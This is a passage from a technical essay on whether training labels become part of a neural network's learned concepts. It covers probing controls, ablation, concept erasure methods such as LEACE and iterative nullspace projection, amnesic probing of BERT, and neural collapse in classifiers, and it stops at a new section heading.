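This objection is largely right, but the result was not quite inevitable. If the one-unit network can have different input and output weights, it can reproduce all three inputs without using the name. It can give the two visual inputs weights of 1/2, the name a weight of zero, and all three outputs weights of 1, so that withholding the name has no effect.

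Gradient descent is unlikely to find this solution, because it changes each input weight in proportion to that input's activity. The name is as active as the visual features, so a network that starts with very small weights will learn to rely on the name, shape and colour about equally. The simulation therefore supports the claim that if a name reaches the infant's memory in the same way as shape and colour, ordinary error-driven learning will make the memory of the toy depend on the name. The simulation assumes that names do reach infants' memories this way.

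The two designs also differ in more than whether the label is an input or an output. Moving the label to the output removed it from the short-term network, where the researchers measured the error. A fairer comparison would keep label outputs in both networks and vary only whether the label was also an input.

### Measuring the representation instead of the response

A later model does not rely on looking time, which is an indirect measure. Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2023), in *Influence of language on perception and concept formation*, simulated twelve areas of the human brain, six for hearing and producing words and six for vision and action. The network learns by strengthening connections between cells that are active together.

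The model learned ten concepts, each from three examples. In the simulated concrete concepts, such as "hammer", all three examples shared features. In the abstract ones, such as "democracy", any two examples shared some features, but no feature belonged to all three. Half of the networks received a word with each example, and the other half received random noise in the language areas. The researchers then tested all the networks without words and measured the distances between their activity patterns.

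Training with words had a large effect on these silent patterns. In the vision and action areas furthest from the input, networks trained with words had a greater distance between different concepts than networks trained without them, by 147 per cent for concrete concepts and 319 per cent for abstract ones. The distance between examples of the same concept was 31 per cent smaller for concrete concepts and 37 per cent smaller for abstract ones. These differences are good evidence that the words shaped what the networks learned, because matched networks started from the same random weights.

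The result is weaker evidence that the words became part of the concepts. The sight of a hammer may reactivate the cells for its word, and since every concept has a different word, these extra cells would make the concepts more distinct even if nothing else about them had changed. Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that words also change the concepts' own cells, because some cells that had responded to only one or two examples of a concept come to respond to all three. They leave to future work a full search for the cells that bind word and concept.

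A more direct test would silence the language areas after training and measure the distances between concepts again. If the concepts stayed apart, the words would have left a lasting change in the vision and action areas. If they moved back together, the separation would have depended on the network reactivating the words.

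## Probing and ablation: whether a label is readable and whether it is used

The language areas of that simulated brain would be easy to silence because its designers gave words their own areas. In most networks, nobody knows in advance where a label is encoded. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, then remove what the probe found and check which of the network's outputs get worse. Both steps can mislead, because the probe may have learned the label by itself, and removing what it found may also remove other information.

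### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of an image network encodes the label "dog". They run a few thousand photographs through the network, record the layer's activation vector *h* for each, and note which photographs show dogs. A linear probe multiplies each entry of *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The probe predicts "dog" when the score *s* is high. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, and the researchers hold out some photographs to measure the probe's accuracy. The score depends only on how far *h* extends along *w*, so a successful probe also suggests that a direction in activation space corresponds to the label.

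A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a fifth of the photographs show dogs, a probe that always predicts "no dog" is right 80 per cent of the time. With text, the label may be predictable from the words alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes linear probes for moral content in language models. For one dataset, it compares them with a classifier based only on word counts, and a probe must beat that classifier by at least 10 points for its result to count.

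A probe's results can depend heavily on how the test prompts are worded. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

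### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect in ELMo, an early language model. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can recognise a word could memorise its tag.

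Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them. They call this a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high score on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point.

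As another baseline, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's vectors for single words but passed them through layers with random weights. A linear probe on these untrained layers scored 96.3 per cent, against 96.6 on ELMo's second trained layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training the layers made almost no difference. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on memorised words on the trained layer.

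The test data may explain many such near-ties. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe language models. In one, a probe could have answered almost 90 per cent of the test items by recalling the only label that the same item had in the training data. When they removed these items, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12 per cent on a trained model and by 25 per cent on a randomly initialised one. The drop was larger for the random model in 11 of the 17 datasets.

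Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. A layer that makes every word easy to identify will also make random tags easy to learn.

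A good control therefore has to account for the shortcut a probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe might have learned only a state's position in the reasoning. One control shuffled the outcomes among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

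### Counting the bits a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard a label is to learn from a layer. Suppose Alice has a list of activation vectors with their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits when *p* is 0.99.

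Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In the simpler of two methods, Alice sends a small first portion of the labels without any help from a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that portion, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ labels in the first portion, the total is

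*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(each later label, given the probe trained on the earlier portions).

The number of bits needed to send a label falls sooner when the label has a clear pattern in the layer than when the probe has to memorise it.

For ELMo's first trained layer, a large probe scored 97.5 per cent on real parts of speech and 91.9 on random tags, a seemingly small difference. By Voita and Titov's other method, which counts the size of the probe directly, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. In ELMo's layer of single-word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but they still took more bits (267 against 163 kilobits). Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version with random weights above the word vectors. On another set of parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained model and 95.7 for the random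 one, and the simpler method gave description lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits.

These controls reduce the risk of crediting a network with what its probe has learned. Researchers still need to compare the network with one trained without the label to find out whether training on the label put the information in the network.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at the chosen point. For example, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes on the language model DeepSeek-R1 predicted its final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85 per cent accuracy, but a probe that could weigh different positions in the text reached 87.98 per cent. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.24 per cent, no better than chance, so the more accurate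 probe was probably reading the answer from the model's activity and not solving the questions itself.

### Switching off selective units

A probe can find information that the network never uses. The simplest way to test for use is to set some units to zero and see whether the output changes. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) did this in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the first, AlexNet, they used 2,500 photographs from 50 categories.

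For each category and layer, the researchers measured each unit's overall activity and its selectivity, defined as its average activity for that category minus its average activity for others. They divided the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four groups by activity, making 16 groups of equal size. They tested how well a linear probe could recognise the category from each group alone. In the ablation, they set the activity of one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct category fell in the classifier's ranking.

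The probes did best on the most selective groups, including units that responded less to the category than to other things. Removing most of these groups made little difference. The large drops came mainly from removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active. For pictures of bookcases, removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer. Hayne and colleagues also tested three other networks on eight categories. Removing the most selective and active group did the most damage in those networks too, though in two of them other groups also mattered.

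The experiment is good evidence that the network can often do without the units a probe reads best. It is weaker evidence that the network does not use them, because each ablation left fifteen sixteenths of the layer intact, and the same information may have been available there. Zeroing a very active unit also changes the activation vector more than zeroing a barely active one, which may explain part of the advantage of active units.

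### Erasing a direction

Since a concept usually spreads over many units, researchers often remove a direction in activation space instead of individual units. Let *u* be a vector of length 1 that points along the label's direction. The amount of *h* that lies along *u* is *h* · *u*, and subtracting it gives

*h*⁻ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

The result has nothing left along *u*, and every direction at right angles to *u* stays as it was.

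Take again the network that has to name an animal and predict its sound. In a layer with two units, the name "dog" lies along *u* = (1, 0). The later layers predict barking from the activity along another direction, *c*, also of length 1. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces the activation vector *h* = *c*.

If *c* = (0, 1), the two directions are orthogonal and *h* · *u* = 0, so erasing the name does not change how strongly the network predicts barking. The name is associated with the concept at this layer.

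Now suppose that *c* = (0.8, 0.6). Its length is still 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but the cosine of its angle with *u* is 0.8. Erasing the name gives

*h*⁻ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6).

What remains has 36 per cent of the concept direction's squared length. The later layers still read barking along *c*, where the signal has also fallen from 1 to *c* · *h*⁻ = 0.36, because the representations of the name and the concept overlap.

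A newly trained probe might still detect barking from (0, 0.6) by giving the second unit more weight, so the test for integration has to use the network's own later layers without retraining them. If the cosine between the same two directions is also 0.8 in the network trained without names, training on the name didn't cause the overlap.

### From repeated projection to exact erasure

In a real network, removing a single direction is seldom enough, because several others may also carry part of the label. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection:

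1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the direction or directions that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

The name comes from linear algebra, in which a classifier's nullspace contains all the vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a label with two values, each round removes one direction. The directions from different rounds are at right angles to one another, so after *n* rounds

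*h*⁻ = *h* − (*h* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − … − (*h* · *u*ₙ)*u*ₙ.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from GloVe, a collection of vectors for single words. A linear classifier initially separated words with male associations from words with female ones perfectly, but after 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A small network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. The method had removed only the information a linear classifier could use, and the later layers of a neural network aren't limited to linear calculations.

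Repeated projection also removes a lot from the vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the average vector for each category, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the vectors less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the label. This holds for any training error that is convex, a class that includes the usual errors for linear classifiers. The method of the same name makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a label with two values, its formula reduces to

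*h*⁻ = *h* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *δ*].

Here *μ* is the average of the activation vectors, *δ* is the difference between the averages for the two label values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and how units vary together. In effect, the method rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the two averages, and then reverses the rescaling.

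LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance.

### Correlated data that look like integration

Even exact erasure can make separate codes appear to overlap. Suppose a language model receives documents tagged by source, "encyclopedia" or "forum", and one unit stores the tag as *a* = 1 for encyclopedia and *a* = −1 for forum. A second unit stores the document's style as *b* = 1 for formal and *b* = −1 for informal. The two codes are completely separate, but nine out of ten encyclopedia documents are formal and nine out of ten forum posts are informal, so *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.8.

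The average activation vector is (1, 0.8) for encyclopedia documents and (−1, −0.8) for forum posts. To make these averages equal, LEACE has to change the style unit as well as the tag unit. The formula gives

*h*⁻ = (0, *b* − 0.8*a*).

For a formal encyclopedia document, the style unit's value falls from 1 to 0.2. Across all documents, the unit's variance falls from 1 to 0.36, the same 36 per cent as in the example with overlapping directions. The model would probably become worse at tasks that depend on style, and a researcher might conclude that the model had integrated the tag with style.

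When the label is an input, the researcher can fix this by computing the erasure from documents in which every combination of tag and style is equally common, giving some forum posts the encyclopedia tag if necessary. The two averages then differ only in the tag unit, so the erasure leaves the style unit intact. This isn't possible with a target label, which the network never receives, so the network trained without the label has to serve as the control.

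*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal. In the example above, the style unit after erasure is positive for every formal document and negative for every informal one, so labelling a document "encyclopedia" whenever the unit is positive would be right 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary training of a linear classifier wouldn't find this rule, because the rare exceptions lie so far on the wrong side that they cancel the benefit.

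Newer methods are designed to protect what the researcher wants to keep. SPLINCE, for example, makes a label linearly unreadable while preserving the covariance between the activity and a chosen task. This is useful for removing a sensitive attribute from a model, but it would bias a test for integration. If the method preserves the concept's link with the activity, the concept may appear undamaged even if its code overlapped with the label's.

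### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with erasure to find out which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They chose six properties, including parts of speech and the places where phrases begin and end. For each property, they trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, erased the property with nullspace projection, and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

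They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to check that the damage didn't come merely from losing dimensions. The other gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the final step, to check that losing this property could explain the damage.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no reliable relation between how readable a property was and how much erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy. A probe could tell with 85.12 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59.25 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. Erasing detailed parts of speech lowered it from 94.12 to 12.31 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.47 per cent.

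In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the high accuracy and makes grammar less necessary. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.89 per cent, and removing random directions lowered it to 57.46. The effect was still small, but erasure now lowered accuracy more than random removal did. Erasing phrase boundaries also had a larger effect in the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using them before the last layer.

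Later layers can restore information that researchers erase from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on the layers after it lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they removed it from a later layer, the loss was about 17 to 46 points. If erasing information at one layer leaves the output unchanged, this may only be because later layers recovered it.

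The large effects in the original experiment were partly the result of the erasure method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated it for three of the six properties. BERT's accuracy in predicting visible words was 94.12 per cent before any erasure, and afterwards it was as follows:

| Property erased | Nullspace projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
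|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Broad parts of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than nullspace projection. This is unsurprising because the method used 779 and 765 projections on vectors with only 768 dimensions. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than random removal, so the claim that BERT uses this information still holds. But the drop for detailed parts of speech is 23 points, compared with 80 under nullspace projection.

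Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for the phrase boundaries and didn't expect useful results from them, so the best-known case of readable but unused information hasn't been retested in a similar way. This criticism applies less to that case than to the other results, though, because the original erasure of phrase beginnings removed only 36 directions and did no harm.

The choice of method can also change which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* reports that when the word was visible to BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer with its own method did the most damage at layer 11, whereas nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6.

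To stop later layers from restoring the information, the same paper erases it at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method called SAL raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency (2.90). A researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

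### An early label in vision transformers

Image networks may have a similar gap between the information that can be read from them and the information they use. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a vector, called a token. Many versions add a CLS token, which summarizes the picture and often supplies the final answer. *Lab Note*, a post from January 2026, describes a test of five such models on ImageNet.

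The experimenter used linear probes at each layer to predict a picture's category from its summary token. In a separate test, the experimenter shuffled the summary tokens within batches of 128 pictures at one layer, so that each picture continued through the network, usually with another picture's token. The category became gradually more readable from layer to layer, but shuffling had little effect on the models' accuracy until the last few layers.

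The post concludes that the models never use the early label information in the summary token. This result is preliminary because the post is informal, uses only part of the ImageNet data, and gives most of its results as graphs. In the version of CLIP tested, the final answer didn't come from the summary token, so shuffling could have had only an indirect effect.

The test also doesn't fully support the conclusion. The patch tokens stayed with the right picture, and later layers could use them to rebuild the summary, much as BERT restored part-of-speech information. The model may therefore make some use of the early information without needing it. The post cites a 2025 study of object counting in vision transformers with similar findings, which makes the basic pattern more credible.

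### Results that would support each verdict

A single test can't show whether a label is integrated or associated. The table lists the combination of results that would support each verdict at one layer. "Damage" means a greater loss than removing the same number of random directions causes, measured with the network's own later layers.

| Verdict | Label readable beyond the controls? | Erasing it damages naming? | Erasing it damages other uses of the concept? | Same erasure in a network trained without the label |
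|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of the label | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not needed |
| Readable but not needed | Yes | No | No | Not needed |
| Associated | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Shared code that doesn't depend on training with the label | Yes | Yes | Yes | As much damage to those other uses |
| Integrated through training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clearly less damage to those other uses |

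In the animal example, naming a dog is the label's own output and predicting its bark is another use of the concept. For an input label such as a source tag, the first kind of damage would be losing the tag's usual effect on the model's answers. Other uses would include answering questions about the document's contents.

The conclusion that a label is only associated with a concept is the easiest to reach by mistake, because it depends on finding that erasing the label does not damage the concept. The erasure may have missed a nonlinear part of the label's encoding, or a later layer may have restored what the researcher removed. To make a convincing case, a researcher would erase the label at every layer from the tested one onwards, show that even a nonlinear probe can no longer find it, and show that the rest of the concept still works.

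Researchers are more likely to conclude wrongly that a label is integrated when the erasure removes too much. For input labels, using balanced examples reduces this risk. For target labels, researchers need to apply the same erasure, on the same examples, to the network trained without the label, and the difference in damage has to exceed chance variation between networks.

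## How labels used as training targets reshape a classifier's layers

A target label can affect a classifier's layers only through the training error, and a short calculation gives the direction in which each label moves the last hidden layer's activity. With enough training, these small movements can arrange that activity around the labels, although real networks usually keep some structure that the labels don't contain.

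### From the training error to the hidden layers

Let *h* be the activation vector of the last hidden layer, often called the features. The network's final step computes a score for each class,

*z* = *Wh* + *b*,

where *W* has one row of weights, *w*ₖ, for each class *k*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The label takes the form of a one-hot vector *y*, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. With *c* as the correct class, the usual training error, known as cross-entropy, is

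*L* = −log *p*_c = −*z*_c + log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

When a score *z*ₖ rises slightly, the last term rises at the rate *p*ₖ. If *k* is the correct class, the first term also falls at the rate 1. The gradient for each score is therefore *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ, the probability minus the target. Since *h* affects each score through the weights *w*ₖ, the gradient at the features is

Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)*w*ₖ = *W*ᵀ(*p* − *y*).

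Gradient descent moves the features towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of the other classes. Among the wrong classes, those with the highest probabilities have the largest effect.

Suppose a network with two units in its last hidden layer has to distinguish dogs, cats and trucks. Its weights are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "cat" and (−1, −1) for "truck", and it has no biases. A photograph of a dog produces the features *h* = (1, 1). The scores are 1, 1 and −2, so the probabilities are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The network has ruled out a truck but can't tell whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The label "dog" gives

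*p* − *y* = (−0.512, 0.488, 0.024),

and the gradient at the features is

−0.512 × (1, 0) + 0.488 × (0, 1) + 0.024 × (−1, −1) = (−0.536, 0.464).

The first unit should become more active and the second less. Training can change *h* only through the weights that produce it. Suppose the previous layer's activity is *a* = (0.6, 0.8), and both units in the last hidden layer simply output their weighted sums. The gradient for each incoming weight is the unit's error signal multiplied by the activity arriving through that weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two weights into the first unit rise by 0.16 and 0.21, and those into the second fall by 0.14 and 0.19. If nothing else changes, the same photograph now produces the features (1.27, 0.77), and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.49 to 0.61. Backpropagation carries the same error signal to earlier layers by multiplying it by each layer's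 weights in turn.

Under the formula *W*ᵀ(*p* − *y*), the features of a poodle photograph and a bulldog photograph move towards the same weights because both are labelled "dog". The formula doesn't measure how much the photographs resemble each other. The weights for "dog" also move towards the features of each dog photograph, so the weights and features increasingly point the same way.

How similar two photographs look still affects how their features move, because all photographs share the network's weights. If another photograph produces the activity *a*′ in the previous layer, the weight change in the example moves its features in the same direction, by an amount proportional to *a* · *a*′. The features of a photograph with similar activity move nearly as far, while those of a photograph with activity at right angles to *a* don't move. Training on the labels therefore moves the features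 of all dog photographs towards one point, but each weight change also moves the features of similar-looking photographs together, whatever their labels.

### Neural collapse

A classifier can name every training photograph correctly and still have some training error, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues beyond this point. They trained three types of image network on seven standard datasets, with equal numbers of examples in each class, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. As training went on, the features and the final weights approached a simple pattern, which they called neural collapse. It has four properties:

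1. Variability collapse: the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
2. Equal spacing: after subtraction of the overall average, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as wide as possible.
3. Alignment: the final weights for each class point in the same direction as its centred mean.
4. Nearest-mean decisions: the network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the features.

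A common measure of variability collapse is the variance of features within classes divided by the variance between class means. It approaches zero as each class's features converge to a single point.

The number of classes determines the angle between the means. Suppose *C* centred means all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, *q*. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

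*C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*q* = 0, which gives *q* = −1/(*C* − 1).

With the four classes cat, dog, truck and ship, every pair of class means has a cosine of −1/3, or an angle of about 109.5 degrees. The four means lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each about 1.63 from the others, so the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as it is from the truck mean.

The one-hot labels have the same arrangement. The code for "cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting the average of the four codes gives (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4). The centred codes for "cat" and "dog" each have a squared length of 3/4, and their dot product is −1/4, so their cosine is −1/3. The cosine for "cat" and "truck" is the same. This calculation uses no photographs, so the spacing in a fully collapsed layer, which matches that of the label codes, contains no information about which things are alike.

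In a fully collapsed layer, the network labels a photograph "dog" using the same pattern that all dog photographs share. Erasing the label would reduce every photograph to the same point, so the label and the concept would overlap completely. But this concept of a dog would be very poor, because it couldn't distinguish a poodle from a bulldog and would place dogs no closer to cats than to ships. A plain classifier also has no second output, such as a prediction of barking, that could show whether erasing the label damages other uses of the concept. How much the labels have changed the network therefore depends on how close it comes to full collapse, and in how many layers.

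### How the label code affects the class means

The match with one-hot labels suggests that a different code would produce a different arrangement. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, examined this mathematically in June 2026. They used a simplified model that treats the features of every training example as freely adjustable, as if the earlier layers could place any image anywhere. They then looked for the features *H*, weights *W* and bias *b* that minimise

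half the average of |*Wh* + *b* − *y*|² + (*λ*_W/2)|*W*|² + (*λ*_H/2)|*H*|² + (*λ*_b/2)|*b*|².

The first term is the squared error between the output and the label code. The other terms penalise large weights, features and biases (regularisation). With squared error, the error signal at the features is *W*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *y*), which again depends on the output minus the label.

In this model, variability collapse occurs with any label code, provided the classes are the same size. Two examples of one class have the same target, so replacing their feature vectors with the average of the two can't increase the total squared error. It also reduces the penalty on large features, unless the vectors were already identical. The best solution must therefore give both examples the same features.

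The spacing of the class means depends on the code and on the bias penalty *λ*_b. With four classes, one-hot codes average 1/4 in each position rather than zero. When the penalty is small, the bias accounts for this average and the uncentred class means have a cosine of −1/3. As the penalty grows, the features have to account for more of the average, and the angles between the means move towards 90°.

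For one-hot labels, the transition depends on *c* = *K*√(*nλ*_W*λ*_H), where *K* is the number of classes and *n* is the number of examples in each. If *c* is 0.2, the cosine stays at −1/3 for any *λ*_b up to 0.25, is −1/7 when *λ*_b is 0.5, and approaches zero as the penalty grows. But after the overall average is subtracted, the cosine is −1/3 in every case. The bias penalty shifts the whole arrangement without changing the relative distances between classes.

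Massion and colleagues also prove that applying one rotation to all the label codes rotates the best final-layer weights but leaves the features unchanged. The class means of the features therefore depend on how the codes lie relative to one another, not on their particular numbers. After such a rotation, the final-layer weights may no longer align with the class means, even though the network computes an equivalent answer.

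No one yet knows exactly which label codes produce equally spaced means. Massion and colleagues conjecture that, with balanced classes, the means have this arrangement or a shifted version of it only if the label codes do too. One-hot codes meet this condition, as do smoothed labels, which give a small part of the target to every class. If the conjecture is correct, a code that placed "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck" would probably produce unequally spaced means.

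This analysis explains how labels alone could produce the arrangement, but it can't show that the images don't matter, because it treats the features as freely adjustable. That assumption leaves out both the images and the shared weights that make the features of similar photographs change together.

### Collapse in networks that process real data

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, removed this assumption for a three-layer network trained on actual examples with squared error. They proved that variability collapse must be nearly complete wherever the training error and its gradient are both small enough, and that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches such points. Their network has an infinitely wide first layer, and the proof doesn't cover the spacing of the class means.

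A second analysis, *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025), shows why depth lets the features of residual networks (ResNets) and transformers adjust almost freely. In both kinds of network, each block adds a correction to the activity it receives.

Suppose a residual network whose activity is a single number has to multiply its input by 2.718. One block can do this with a weight of 1.72, because it outputs the input plus 1.72 times the input. The penalty on large weights depends on the sum of their squares, which is 2.95 here. Ten blocks can produce the same result with weights of about 0.105 each, which reduces the sum to 0.11. With 100 blocks, the sum is about 0.01. A sufficiently deep network can therefore move every training image to its ideal position with almost no penalty, as the simplified model assumes.

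From this, Súkeník and colleagues prove that the best possible weights come closer to full collapse as the number of blocks grows, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of blocks. The result holds for both cross-entropy and squared error, but it requires balanced classes and, for image networks, training images that are all different. If each block has two layers of weights, as is common, the penalty on the blocks' weights must also get weaker as the network gets deeper.

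The theorem describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. To see what ordinary training does, the researchers trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 passes through image and film-review datasets. The deeper networks came closer to collapse. The researchers don't expect the same result in language-model pretraining, where one context can have many correct next words and so doesn't belong to a single class.

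Classifiers in ordinary use may be far from full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the degree of collapse depends heavily on the task. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 0.0001 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but exceeds 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, so photographs in one ImageNet class still differ from one another more than the class means do.

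Collapse also depends on training time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it within the standard number of training steps, either for a residual network on two image datasets or for BERT on two text datasets.

Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends to images the network hasn't seen. This matters because shaping concerns how a network represents new examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, didn't show collapse on test images. In several settings, greater collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance on test images or on new tasks. Other researchers have found that collapse extends to new images and even new classes.

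### How far collapse reaches into earlier layers

*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which some collapse also occurred before the last hidden layer, usually more in later layers than in earlier ones. This suggests that the labels affect more than the network's final step. Within-class variance fell mostly in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. On simple datasets, collapse sometimes took only a few layers, while on complex ones it took the whole network. Some network designs did not show the pattern uniformly.

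Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, find that in an idealised deep network without nonlinear functions, every layer multiplies the variance ratio by the same factor. If the factor is 0.9, the ratio after sixteen layers is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent of its value at the input. Each layer reduces the ratio less in a wider network. When the network is wide enough, the only feature of its size that affects the total reduction is the number of layers divided by the width, so doubling both leaves the reduction roughly unchanged.

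The rule assumes that the classes are already arranged symmetrically in the inputs, as if cats looked no more like dogs than like trucks, so it can't explain how a network would lose the resemblance between cats and dogs in the photographs. Gawade and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on less symmetrical data, and found that variability, unequal spacing and misalignment all decreased from layer to layer. The network collapsed more strongly in its deeper layers than their theory predicted.

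Larger networks trained on images showed a similar trend. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each. Their measure of within-class variability was lower in deeper layers and fell at every layer as training went on. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, and the class means moved towards equal spacing.

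Classes can still differ in how they relate to one another when their means are equally far apart. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also recorded which units tended to vary together within each class. These patterns remained much more alike for some pairs of classes than for others. Much of the difference seems to come from units that stayed inactive for whole classes, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

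The theory for very deep networks only partly explains what happens in earlier layers. Súkeník and colleagues show that as a network gets deeper, any fixed number of layers at the end, such as the last five, should approach collapse. Their proof doesn't establish what happens across a fixed fraction of the network, such as the last tenth, which would be a hundred layers in a network of a thousand.

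### Features that don't predict the label

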